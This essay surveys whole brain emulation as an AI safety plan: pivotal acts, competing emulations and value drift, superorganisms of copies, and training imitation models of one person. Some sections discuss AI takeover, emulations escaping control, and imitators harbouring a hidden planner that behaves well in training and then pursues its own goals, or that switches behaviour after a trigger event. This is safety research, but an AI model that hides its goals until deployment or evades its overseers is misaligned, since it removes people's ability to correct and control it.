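The standard objection to all these plans is that they come too late. An emulation is a program with human-level intelligence, so anyone who can run one already has a kind of human-level AI. They could remove its need for sleep, strip out whatever the work doesn't require and enlarge the rest. Before long they would have something more capable than a person and much less human. Even if they refused to do this, someone who stole their work might do it.

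Whether this follows depends on how they made the emulation. Technicians who had copied a brain's wiring and the local rules of its cells might have a running mind but little idea how it thinks. They could duplicate it and speed it up, but they couldn't design a better one. If they had instead worked out the brain's learning algorithm, and needed the scan only to supply one person's memories and character, they could have built a mind more easily without the scan. That mind would not have had any particular person's values.

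Steven Byrnes makes this distinction in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), and he doubts that copying alone will work. One reason is that any model of a neuron will contain errors. An engineer who cannot remove them all has to know which ones matter, which requires knowing what the neurons are for. A delay of a few milliseconds may be harmless in one circuit but ruinous in one that locates sounds.

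*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that, in principle, engineers could scan every atom in a brain and simulate those atoms without understanding anything about how the brain works. But a real project would have to leave things out to save effort, and would build small models to test its methods. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, which AI developers could then train for their own purposes.

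The post offers little support for this beyond observing that people who think emulation is feasible usually propose some shortcut. That is true, but some shortcuts don't reveal how people think. For example, davidad hopes to predict a cell's proteins from its shape, which would save a great deal of microscopy but reveal almost nothing about how the brain learns. The danger comes mainly from the slow learning rules, which a useful emulation probably needs.

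Arbital lists running emulated people at high speed as a potential pivotal act. It also lists, as a catastrophe, a brain scan so detailed that researchers work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, which quickly leads to unaligned AI. The same scan might lead to either outcome. A team of emulations could act first only if the first working emulation came some time before anyone understood it well enough to build something stronger.

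When an AI makes the emulations, stronger AI necessarily exists before they do. The plan then depends entirely on that AI being trustworthy and on its makers keeping their lead.

### The case against planning to act alone

Critch's essay is about laboratories that intend to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, even if nobody gets hurt. Most of it would apply to a team with emulations. Critch had heard dozens of people argue as follows:

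1. AGI could cause human extinction.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepts the first claim, and would accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows". The third would then not follow, because other people in the world could act. A laboratory could demonstrate alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

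Critch also thinks that the intention does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other institutions stop cooperating with the laboratory. Its staff grow suspicious of one another as people join and leave. Competitors fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the team does acquire a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

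A team of copies of one person would avoid some of the internal distrust, since it would have no new recruits. But outsiders would probably find it more frightening, and with good reason, because it would have no dissenting employee to decide that the plan had gone wrong and tell someone.

Critch does not oppose humanity having some emergency means of shutting down out-of-control AI, but does not want AI developers to plan it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an alternative, a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each put part of the system in place. Critch admits this would require solving many difficult coordination problems, but expects it to alarm people less because no one would be trying to change the whole world at once.

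Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen a frightening example of a pivotal act because, he wrote, "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". His point is fair, since a system that can shut down any computer is dangerous whoever builds it. But several governments that can block one another are probably easier to restrain than one team with a secret plan.

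Other critics doubted that governments would do anything. In the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth noted that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Another commenter said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour acting alone have thought of the United Nations but given up on persuading it. One critic later conceded, in a review of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research over the previous year, though a ban still looked unlikely.

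Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could disempower humanity but calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of risk, even if no single one is decisive. He adds that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order. He thinks existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and would respond more effectively than Yudkowsky expects.

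Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to feel ashamed of discussing pivotal acts, because if one proved necessary, people who had thought about it openly for years would be less likely to botch it than people who rushed into it at the last minute. Bensinger also pointed out that a policy can cause no harm itself and still leave people unsafe. For example, early in the pandemic, American regulators blocked COVID tests to prevent harm from bad ones, and the shortage did much more harm. Another participant was unconvinced, and put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent.

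Part of this dispute is about terminology. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests the term "AI defense system", which could mean one act or many. The distinction hardly matters for human-level emulations, because they would need other people's cooperation either way.

### Who would have agreed to it

Critch originally wrote about "legitimate" regulation. One commenter objected that calling a medical test illegitimate, for example, conflates whether it works, whether it has side effects and whether a regulator has approved it. Critch agreed and wrote instead about "a broader base of consensual actors".

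It helps to separate these questions for emulations too, because a team might be right about the danger and able to end it without having anyone's consent.

Choosing a trustworthy person to copy would not settle this. Suppose a project scanned a widely respected judge. She has authority because a government appointed her, and higher courts can overrule her. Her copy might have all her wisdom, but it would have no appointment and no court above it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an emulated person could be very powerful and disconnected from humanity, so the copy might also lose touch with the people its decisions affected.

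Governments could give the team a mandate, with a fixed task, public reports and an off switch that someone else controls. The emulations would then be something like civil servants, and the governments would be responsible for the act. But governments that could agree on this might well be able to agree to halt dangerous AI and enforce the halt with human staff.

The team would have to keep everyone else from building dangerous AI, without a mandate, until safe methods existed, which might take decades. Someone would have to decide which computers were too large, which research was too risky and what to do about countries that disagreed. Making those decisions would amount to governing other people, and the volunteer who agreed to have her brain scanned could not consent to that on their behalf.

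## Many emulations in competition

A project could avoid giving so much power to one volunteer or a small team by emulating many people. If thousands of emulations with different opinions had to bargain with one another, no single one could easily impose its faults on everybody else. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth describes a world of competing emulations as one "I would actually want to live in", and as more interesting than one where an AI company builds a benevolent machine god.

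But emulated people would disagree as much as living people do, and they would have more ways of getting what they want.

### Humans are not aligned with one another

Roger Dearnaley's 2023 essay *3. Uploading* argues that humans are not necessarily aligned with human values just because they have them, as some people on LessWrong assume. Stalin had human desires, but they did not benefit the people of the Soviet Union. If having such desires made people care about everyone else's, nobody would have needed to invent locks or the police. Dearnaley notes that wanting what is best for another person is unusual enough to have a special name, love.

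Dearnaley describes a fully aligned agent as having no interests of its own and staying alive only to keep helping. Even very good parents fall short of that. Most of life doesn't require such a strict standard. A doctor who wants a high salary and long holidays can still look after patients well, but those patients can sue, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. An emulation that thought faster than its judges and could copy itself to another country would be much harder to restrain.

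Dearnaley thinks aligned AI is the only way to make emulation safe, whereas others have called emulation the only solution to alignment. Someone who raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless against a new Stalin who had reached 10,000. Dearnaley wants an aligned superintelligence, at least twice as intelligent as any emulation, to run a legal system that stops the cleverest emulations from exploiting everybody else. If that is right, emulation cannot help solve alignment, because it becomes safe only after alignment is solved.

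Dearnaley thinks that emulation without aligned AI is more likely to end badly than AI without emulation. This is harder to accept because, as Dearnaley acknowledges, most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, and an AI might have neither. A world run by a selfish billionaire's emulation would probably still have people in it. But a cruel ruler could be worse than an indifferent machine. One commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* recalled that some preachers have seemed suspiciously pleased that Hell exists, and feared that somebody with enough power would build one.

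### What power does to people

A project could try to exclude people like Stalin by choosing decent people to emulate, but decent people may change when they gain power. Psychologists have run some small experiments on the effects of power, but nobody has studied people with anything like an emulation's advantages.

In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues described a game, played for real money, in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could take more by making the group as a whole poorer. Leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Leaders who had tested as honest behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

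Katherine DeCelles and colleagues had found more reason for hope in 2012. They asked people to write about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day, then let each person take up to ten points from a shared pot. People who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about power, people who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and people who cared a lot took about 5.5.

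Writing about power for a few minutes is not much like having it, and some experiments that use this exercise have failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that it made people worse at seeing other people's points of view. When twenty universities repeated one of those experiments a decade later, they did not find the effect.

Real autocrats are a better guide to how people handle great power, and their record is terrible. But Dearnaley admits that they could be a biased sample, since most of them fought for the job and may have been ruthless to begin with. A project that chose someone with no wish for power would avoid this bias, but that person's character would still have to last through decades of subjective time with more power than any autocrat has had.

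If an emulation became a tyrant, Dearnaley doubts that virtual palaces and servants would satisfy it, because dictators also want security, admiration and control over how other people live. They rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power.

### Whom to emulate first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) looked at how institutions had chosen astronauts, judges and DNA donors, and drew up criteria for the first person to upload. They say candidates should be volunteers aged between 21 and 65, with the upper limit taken from the rules for airline pilots. A long training period, like an astronaut's, would let the project get to know the candidates and give them time to back out. Their ideal candidate is a competent researcher who is contented, dislikes conflict, cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in power.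 They recommend against choosing that person by popular election.

Feygin and colleagues would also bar everyone who works on the project, and their relatives, from volunteering. Staff might feel pressure to volunteer, and their colleagues could not stay objective about them. The rule makes sense, but it conflicts with the plan to copy trusted alignment researchers, since the best of them would probably be advising the project.

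Some of the other criteria conflict. Feygin and colleagues want someone who highly values both personal achievement and the welfare of others, but in surveys people who value one more tend to value the other less. An emulation so averse to conflict that it gave way whenever anyone pressed it could also be dangerous, and it would be useless for stopping a determined AI developer. Questionnaires are also easy to cheat on, and anyone who badly wanted to become the first superhuman mind would know to hide it.

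Wyeth suggests choosing the first few batches of emulations for philosophical competence, so that they do not make a moral mistake permanent. A critic replied that many people would oppose this because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's. For example, philosophically skilled people are much more likely to be atheists. The critic is evidently Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, since the comments mention two essays as background to the critic's thinking and LessWrong's page *Human-AI Safety* lists both under Dai's name.

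Wyeth also hoped to be in an early batch and, if so, would probably try to put "a lot of rationalists in the second batch" (people from the community around LessWrong). Most people would probably favor those who think like them, so whoever chose the first ten originals might strongly influence who the next thousand were.

### An economy of copies

Once emulations can do paid work, employers will have much of the say in which ones get copied. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the result many times should take far fewer resources than scanning a different brain for every emulation. Copies of a few people could therefore fill all the jobs in an economy.

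The economist Robin Hanson began to work out what this economy would be like in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). If employers can copy a good worker in minutes, they will keep making copies for as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. This competition drives wages down towards the running cost. Hanson explained the rule to Gizmodo, and it comes to

wage = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of copies made after the training, and e is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

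Suppose the hardware to run an emulation costs $5 an hour and training the emulation as a tax lawyer costs $1 million. If it works for 10,000 hours and has no copies, the training adds $100 to the cost of each hour. With 10,000 copies, it adds one cent. The hourly wage for tax lawyers then falls to little more than $5, and living tax lawyers have to find other work.

At present, emulations would be far too expensive to compete with human professionals. At djbinder's prices, each subjective hour of work would cost $8,000. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 40 to match a professional who charges $200 an hour, which would take about eleven years if it halved every two years.

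Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world of many competing emulations. In this world, most emulations run much faster than humans, live in a few crowded cities and spend most of their time working. Employers usually copy whole teams together. Most copies exist only to finish one short task and are then deleted.

In Hanson's account, living humans have comfortable lives at the margins of this society because total wealth rises. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, warns that they might be poor. The outcome for each person would depend largely on what they owned, since people with only a job would lose it to a copy, while shareholders in a chip factory might become very rich. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers. In the long run, land and energy would stay scarce but labour would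 not, so human wages could well fall too low to live on.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, asked in Econlib (2016) why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Such selection would undermine many of Hanson's predictions, because he often predicts what emulations will do from what typical humans do. It would also weaken the safety case for emulation, because people who hope that emulations will preserve human values are presumably thinking of ordinary people, who love their families and sometimes disobey their bosses.

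### How values change when nobody's mind changes

Even a slight preference among employers would have large effects over time. Call all the copies of one original a lineage, and suppose that one lineage makes up 1 per cent of all emulations. It is a little more profitable than the rest, so it grows 10 per cent more than they do in each round of copying. If its share is p, its share after the next round is

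p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p).

The ratio of this lineage to the rest of the population starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 100 rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, to roughly 139 to 1. The lineage then makes up 99.3 per cent of the population.

The early rounds would not look alarming, because the lineage would still have only a 2.6 per cent share after ten of them and would not pass half until the forty-ninth. One hundred rounds would take 2,500 years in a biological population with 25-year generations, but only a little over eight years for emulations that made new copies every month.

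Now suppose the lineage is more profitable because its members do not mind missing a friend's wedding to finish a job. At the start 1 per cent of emulations feel this way, and eight years later nearly all of them do, although no individual emulation has changed its mind. Value drift happens within one mind, so someone could in principle detect it by comparing an emulation with an earlier backup. Here every emulation could match its backup perfectly, so somebody would have to count the copies to notice the change.

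Hanson had predicted something like this in 1994. He expected cheap replication to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again, and he thought most emulations would come to value life even when it was hard or short.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. If competitors learned the lineage's methods after 20 rounds, its share would stop growing at about 6 per cent. They could easily copy a better filing system, but if the advantage came from not caring about weddings, they could match it only by changing their own values. The size of the advantage also matters. A lineage that grew only 1 per cent faster would need more than 460 rounds to reach half.

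Dearnaley proposes giving each original one vote, to be shared with all its copies. A lineage with 99 per cent of the population could not then vote itself into power, but it could still own most of the economy. A limit on the number of copies would be more effective, as long as every country enforced it. Shulman doubts they would. If emulations let an economy double every few weeks, any country that restricted them would soon be much weaker than one that did not.

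### Copies that act as one

In the 2010 paper that raised this problem, Shulman also argued that the winners would probably be groups of copies acting almost as a single agent. Shulman called these groups superorganisms and defined them by their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

This willingness would be very profitable. Suppose an employer saves the state of an emulated programmer when she is well rested and working at her best. For each short job, the employer starts a fresh copy, lets it work for an hour and deletes it, and so never pays for hours when she is tired. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold. An employer could also teach a million copies in slightly different ways, keep the best and delete the others. If such methods let a lineage grow twice as fast as the rest in each round, it would go from 1 per cent to more than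 half of the population in seven rounds.

Most people would object to being deleted after an hour, but some would not. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might think deletion is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even if such people were rare at first, they could eventually make up most of the population.

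Regular deletion would also keep the copies loyal, because a copy that lasts only a day has little time to develop ideas of its own. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully tested person, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that the government could use these copies to protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

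These groups would also be harder to deter from war. Ordinary people would be horrified at the idea of destroying a rival country in a surprise attack if retaliation would kill 90 per cent of their own population. A superorganism, however, could replace its lost copies once it had built new hardware.

But copies might make treaties easier to enforce. Two rival powers could let joint teams of inspectors examine everything in both countries. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would then return to their saved states, so they could not take military secrets home. Shulman thinks agreements like this could eventually produce a singleton, a single authority strong enough to end dangerous competition. That would reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger from an authority with bad values.

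Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that groups of copies would probably not get nearly so large. In nature and human society, small groups such as sports teams share values much more closely than large ones such as nations. Copies in different jobs would learn different things and might be hard to merge again. A company that used one version for everything would lose to companies with specialists. Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

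Hanson is probably right about specialists, but soldiers and police officers could start every day from the same saved state and still do much of their work. Even an economy of independent traders needs someone to enforce contracts, and if all the enforcers were copies of one person, that person's values would matter a great deal.

### The second transition

Some of these emulations would work on AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a world that gets emulation first has to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and then of the artificial superintelligence they build. The risks add up unless the first transition makes the second one safer.

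Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence without emulations has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that the arrival of emulations has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If emulations come first and don't change the risk from superintelligence, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, lower than the 0.7 without emulations. To break even, emulations would have to reduce the risk from superintelligence to about 22 per cent.

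Salamon gave several reasons to think that emulations could help make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. A country with the same lead in emulation could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, giving them 4,000 years to work on safety. At five times human speed they would have 20 years, which is still useful. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to fast emulations, giving them longer to understand each generation of AI before the next one appeared. And having lived through one upheaval, they might take the next one more seriously.

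But all of this requires somebody who can wait without being overtaken. In a competitive economy, a company whose emulations spend 20 subjective years on safety will probably lose to one whose emulations spend two. Caution would then gradually disappear, like any other habit that makes a lineage of emulations slightly less profitable. Shulman similarly worried that competition could force everyone to adopt changes that made emulations more productive at some risk to their sanity or values.

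The dangers also depend on when emulation arrives. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that sooner is probably safer, because slower computers would make the effects more gradual. By djbinder's estimates, all the chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. Governments could learn a lot from 2,000 emulations before they had to deal with two billion. If the first emulation arrived after the same money could buy a million times as much computing, two billion might follow almost immediately.

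Eckersley and Sandberg suggested more tentatively that scientists should scan brains before fully understanding them, because the first generation of emulations would then include more people. They also thought that a great deal depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors, but if thieves can easily take them over, an emulation could use stolen processors to multiply. Publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer if processors are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are not. On balance, they leaned towards open research.

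### Could emulations keep one another in order?

Wyeth does not think emulations would need a superintelligence to police them. Wyeth thinks the project should emulate more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some emulations turn out to be evil, Wyeth expects the others to "band together and enforce norms, exactly like we do now".

People do control dangerous individuals in this way, but a murderer today is about as strong and clever as the neighbours and cannot be copied a thousand times overnight. Another commenter argued that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that emulation would allow bigger ones than ever. Modern democracies are stable partly because their people could overthrow the government. Emulations on a private server could not overthrow anyone, and the server's owner could do anything to them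 without being found out.

Wyeth was not convinced. Wyeth expected people to put an enormous amount of thought into planning for emulation once it looks practical, and could already see several reasonable plans. People probably will put in that thought, but the most powerful would also have the most influence over which plan everyone adopts.

Norms might not survive competition either. If breaking a norm let a lineage grow 10 per cent faster in each round, the people who kept it would fall from 99 per cent of the population to less than 1 per cent in a hundred rounds. To prevent this, they would have to punish the first offenders while they were still numerous enough to do so.

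The commenter who feared that somebody would build a Hell also asked which of two competing corporations would win if Corporation A used only faithful emulations and Corporation B redesigned its minds for intelligence without caring how inhuman they became. Wyeth answered that regulators could shut Corporation B down, that emulations might learn to improve themselves safely with almost no competitive disadvantage, or that an early team of them might perform a pivotal act. Any of these could work, but the first needs a regulator that reaches every country, the second needs a solution to safe self-improvement, and the third returns power to a small team.

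Wei Dai worried more about moral error, that people with the resources of whole galaxies might do terrible things with them or waste most of what those resources could achieve. Wyeth took the first possibility seriously and admitted that the record so far is not great, since societies have both animal cruelty laws and factory farms. Among emulations, surveillance might make such laws easier to enforce, but any cruelty could happen on a far larger scale. Wyeth, who wrote "I'm trying not to die here," was less concerned about wasting 10 or 20 per cent of the future.

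Factory farming is a difficult example for Wyeth's view. It continues because most people accept it, so banding together to enforce norms would not stop it. Dai would rather pause AI until people understand much better how to make progress in philosophy. Dai regarded emulating carefully selected people as "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", partly because power might corrupt them.

### Controlling emulations and treating them well

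Many methods that would make emulations safer would be wrong to use on a person. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this conflict in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* through an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and at first she is an incoherent average of them. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and for about another million before she can think clearly. She is then intelligent enough for safety rules to apply, so the company secretly puts her in virtual situations to see what she will do.

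The company also confines Emma, monitors her and changes her goals, which are all common ideas in AI safety. If Emma is conscious, the company has imprisoned her, deceived her and altered what she cares about. Bradley and Saad argue for delaying systems like Emma until people know how to make them safe without mistreating them.

A copy of one willing volunteer would avoid some of this, since the volunteer could consent beforehand and the copy might need less repair. But testing whether an emulation can resist temptation requires deceiving her, and restoring a backup means deleting someone who may have lived for months since it was made. Hanson's idea of agreeing to the terms in advance helps only if the copy still agrees later. Even if a volunteer sincerely accepts that each copy will last a week, a copy could feel differently on the seventh day.

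Nobody knows for certain whether an emulation would have experiences. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals, under which people should assume that an emulated mouse may be able to suffer as a real mouse can, and treat it accordingly. The same reasoning would give a human emulation much the same moral claims as a human.

Dearnaley reaches a similar conclusion for practical reasons. Few people would volunteer if they expected to become slaves, and emulations would resent slavery as much as anyone. One commenter on the essay would still edit and control a human emulation if humanity's survival depended on it, but admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a more or less human mind. *Superintelligence 18* notes that selection could favour minds that like being treated as slaves, so competition might eventually remove the resentment,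 though this probably would not make the treatment acceptable.

Giving emulations rights would make them harder to control. An emulation with a right to privacy could refuse to let inspectors read its neurons, and one with a right to life could refuse to be replaced with a backup. But denying them rights would be dangerous too. Wyeth expects most emulations to care about their originals, but thinks one forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life.

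## An emulation learned from data, and whether alignment reduces to emulation

Scanning a brain currently destroys it, and a scan would not show how the person's synapses change with experience. In 2025 Cole Wyeth proposed a way around both problems in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Developers would record a living person's behavior and brain activity at the same time, then train a program to imitate her. If the training went well enough, the program would be an emulation made without mapping her synapses.

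Wyeth also claims, more generally, that aligning a powerful AI with someone probably amounts to emulating that person, even if the developers think they are doing something else.

### Training a program to be one person

Imitation learning means training a program to predict what somebody will do. To imitate a lawyer, developers might collect every email she received and every reply she wrote. The program reads an email and assigns a probability to each possible next word of her reply. Training then adjusts the program to give the word she actually wrote a higher probability. Language models are first trained in much the same way, but on the writing of millions of people.

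Wyeth's method has a few extra steps:

1. The developers start with an untrained network. Fine-tuning a large language model would be quicker, but that model might already be smarter than the lawyer in some ways. If the training fails, it is better to be left with a program that is not much smarter than she is.
2. They give the network recordings from her brain and body as well as the emails, which makes her actions much easier to predict.
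3. They make the recordings steadily older. A recording from a tenth of a second before she types a word mostly shows a choice she has already made, so the network could read off the choice without learning how she thinks. With a recording from a minute before, it has to work out how she got from there to the word.

By the end, the network might have only yesterday's recording and a log of everything she has seen and heard since. The most reliable way to fill the gap may be to do the same thinking she did.

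Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is that the lawyer's behavior depends on the world around her. If she is on the phone to her brother, a network that doesn't receive his side of the call has to predict what he is saying, so it learns to model him too. To prevent this, the developers would have to record everything outside her that affects what she does. Wyeth expects this to require a very carefully constructed environment and is not sure how hard that would be. Such an environment would also limit what the network could learn about her, since people reveal a lot of their character in places where nobody could set up recording equipment.

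A simpler approach is "sideloading", or prompting an ordinary language model with a very long description of a person and asking it to act as them. One commenter on Wyeth's proposal, whose group practises sideloading, finds the results surprisingly good. Wyeth doubts that such a copy would behave like the person in unfamiliar situations, and thinks prompting is even less likely to work than fine-tuning.

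Another commenter suggested letting an AI learn about the world in general and then extracting its model of one human. Such a model could draw on everything the AI had learned about psychology and neuroscience, and the developers could extract a new one whenever the person changed. But they would first have to find the model of that person among everything else the AI had learned. Wyeth thought this would be harder than pure imitation.

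### Predicting someone can be harder than being them

A program that predicts a person perfectly might still work nothing like that person. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of someone who multiplies two large primes and writes down the product, followed by the primes. Writing this takes a moment, but a program that has read only the product must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder.

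The same is true of human mistakes. A tired lawyer gets a date wrong without any effort. A program that predicts the mistake has to have the right date, detect that she is tired and calculate which wrong date she will give. Yudkowsky compares such a program to an actress who plays a character so well that she makes all the character's errors. The actress doesn't share the character's limits, and she may have quite different aims.

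Wyeth accepts this argument and explains the difficulty in terms of computation. Suppose developers already had a perfect simulation of the lawyer. One run would produce a realistic email. But to predict the eleventh word of a real email from the first ten, they would have to run the simulation many times, keep the runs that began with the same ten words, and count how often each word came next. If each word had a one in ten chance of matching, only one run in ten billion would be usable. A cleverer prediction method would therefore do better than the simulation, and training would favour it.

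This is why Wyeth wants the brain recordings. If they determined exactly what the recorded person would write, one run of the simulation would give the right answer, and a clever actress would have no advantage over it. The plan is to make her writing so easy to predict that simulating her is the best way to predict it.

The plan's last step works against this, because the recordings determine less as they get older, and the actress regains her advantage. Wyeth presumably hopes that the network will have learned to simulate the lawyer by then and will keep doing so. That might happen, since training usually adjusts what a network already does rather than starting over, but nobody has tested it.

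In an April 2023 comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that language models would think very differently from humans and could eventually become much smarter. But the training task does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It might think through a problem in order to predict a human's answer, or it might use its prediction of what a human would say to think through the problem.

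Suppose the model has to write the report an engineer would write about a bridge. It might find the bridge's weak point itself and then consider whether the engineer would notice it. Or it might find the weak point only by simulating the engineer's inspection. The two methods could produce identical reports, but only the second would be anything like an emulation.

### How much brain data there is

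Mineault and colleagues discuss a similar idea, which they call an embodied digital twin. Developers would train a network on brain activity and behaviour, then give it a simulated body. The researchers counted about 100,000 hours of freely available brain recordings. Much of this comes from epilepsy patients, who sometimes have electrodes in their brains for a week or more while doctors look for the source of their seizures.

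Electrodes like these mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. Recordings of single neurons, all from animals, total about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). Recording a whole human brain for one hour would yield 86 billion neuron-hours, about 26,000 times as much.

Developers may not need to record every neuron, because neurons tend to be active in groups. Mineault and colleagues estimated the number of independent activity patterns in several animals' brains. They found about 30 in the worm *C. elegans*, a tenth of the number of neurons it has, and hundreds in a larval zebrafish, less than a thousandth of its neuron count. Estimates for the mouse range from 10,000 to a million, so it is hard to guess the number for a human. Recordings can also undercount the patterns, because an animal that does little during an experiment shows fewer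 than its brain can produce.

The number of neurons that scientists can record at once with electrodes doubles about every five years. Mineault and colleagues expect recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace by 2035. At the same rate, recording a whole human brain would take another 120 years. Imaging methods are improving about three times as fast, but they mostly require genetically altering neurons to light up when active, and few volunteers would agree to that.

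Some results from animals are encouraging. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats move. Although the network learned only from the movements, its activity came to resemble activity in the parts of a real rat's brain that control movement. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to ordinary videos. It also predicted their responses to kinds of images it had not seen in training.

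A network trained on behaviour can develop some of the same mechanisms as a brain, and one trained on brain activity can handle some new situations. But values are evident far less often than walking or seeing, so there would be much less data to train on.

Mineault and colleagues say the safety case for digital twins depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. One is that brain data would rule out dangerous minds that behavioural data alone would not.

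### Whether an imitator would be dangerous

Even an imperfect imitation might be safer than other kinds of AI. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that took over the world and killed everyone would be a terrible imitation of a human. Training pushes the program to imitate humans well, so anyone who expects a catastrophe should explain carefully how it would happen.

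Cohen and Hutter reply to six such explanations, most of which involve some part of the program pursuing aims of its own. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). People make plans, so a program that imitates them has to learn to plan. But "win this case" is a simpler goal than "win this case as a busy lawyer with two children would", so a program imitating that lawyer might learn the simpler goal and pursue it far more ruthlessly than she would.

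Cohen and Hutter answer that the recordings would contain plenty of evidence against the simpler goal. The lawyer goes home at six, forgets things and accepts a reasonable settlement. A program that predicted she would do anything to achieve that goal would predict her behavior badly, and training would correct it. Their answer seems right for anything she does often.

An imitator could also contain a hidden planner that behaves well during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a planner would be unlikely to survive training. They reason that another part of the network would have to do the imitating, while the planner would only have to approve the result every time, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to remove the planner or reuse its connections for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive,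 because it depends partly on how developers design the network. Wyeth is less confident and suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default.

The basic argument also has a gap because, although no human has ever controlled the whole world, none has had an easy opportunity to. We cannot tell from the lawyer's emails what she would do with such an opportunity, and the way people have behaved after gaining much less power is not reassuring.

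An imitator that is only as capable as the lawyer would not have the opportunity either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to think that pure imitation would produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. This makes imitators safer, but one imitator is then only about as useful as one more lawyer, and turning it into a superintelligence would require something other than imitation.

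### Situations nobody recorded

The most obvious approach is to reward the imitator for good results. Developers of language models already do this. They train a model to predict text, then reward it for answers people like and penalise it for straying too far from its original predictions. The penalty is supposed to keep its behaviour human.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) followed up a circulating draft of Cohen and Hutter's argument with a more cautious result. It showed that the penalty can fail even if the imitator reasons perfectly.

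Consider an ideal imitator that takes every possible explanation of the lawyer's behaviour seriously and prefers simpler ones. Each extra bit that an explanation takes to write down halves its starting probability. Now compare two explanations:

- The lawyer will go on behaving as she always has.
- The lawyer will go on behaving as she always has until some event E happens for the first time, and will then do whatever maximises a score U.

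The second explanation is Δ bits longer than the first because it must also describe E and U and include a little extra code. The imitator therefore gives the second at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the first. The two explanations make exactly the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data about the lawyer from before then can change the ratio.

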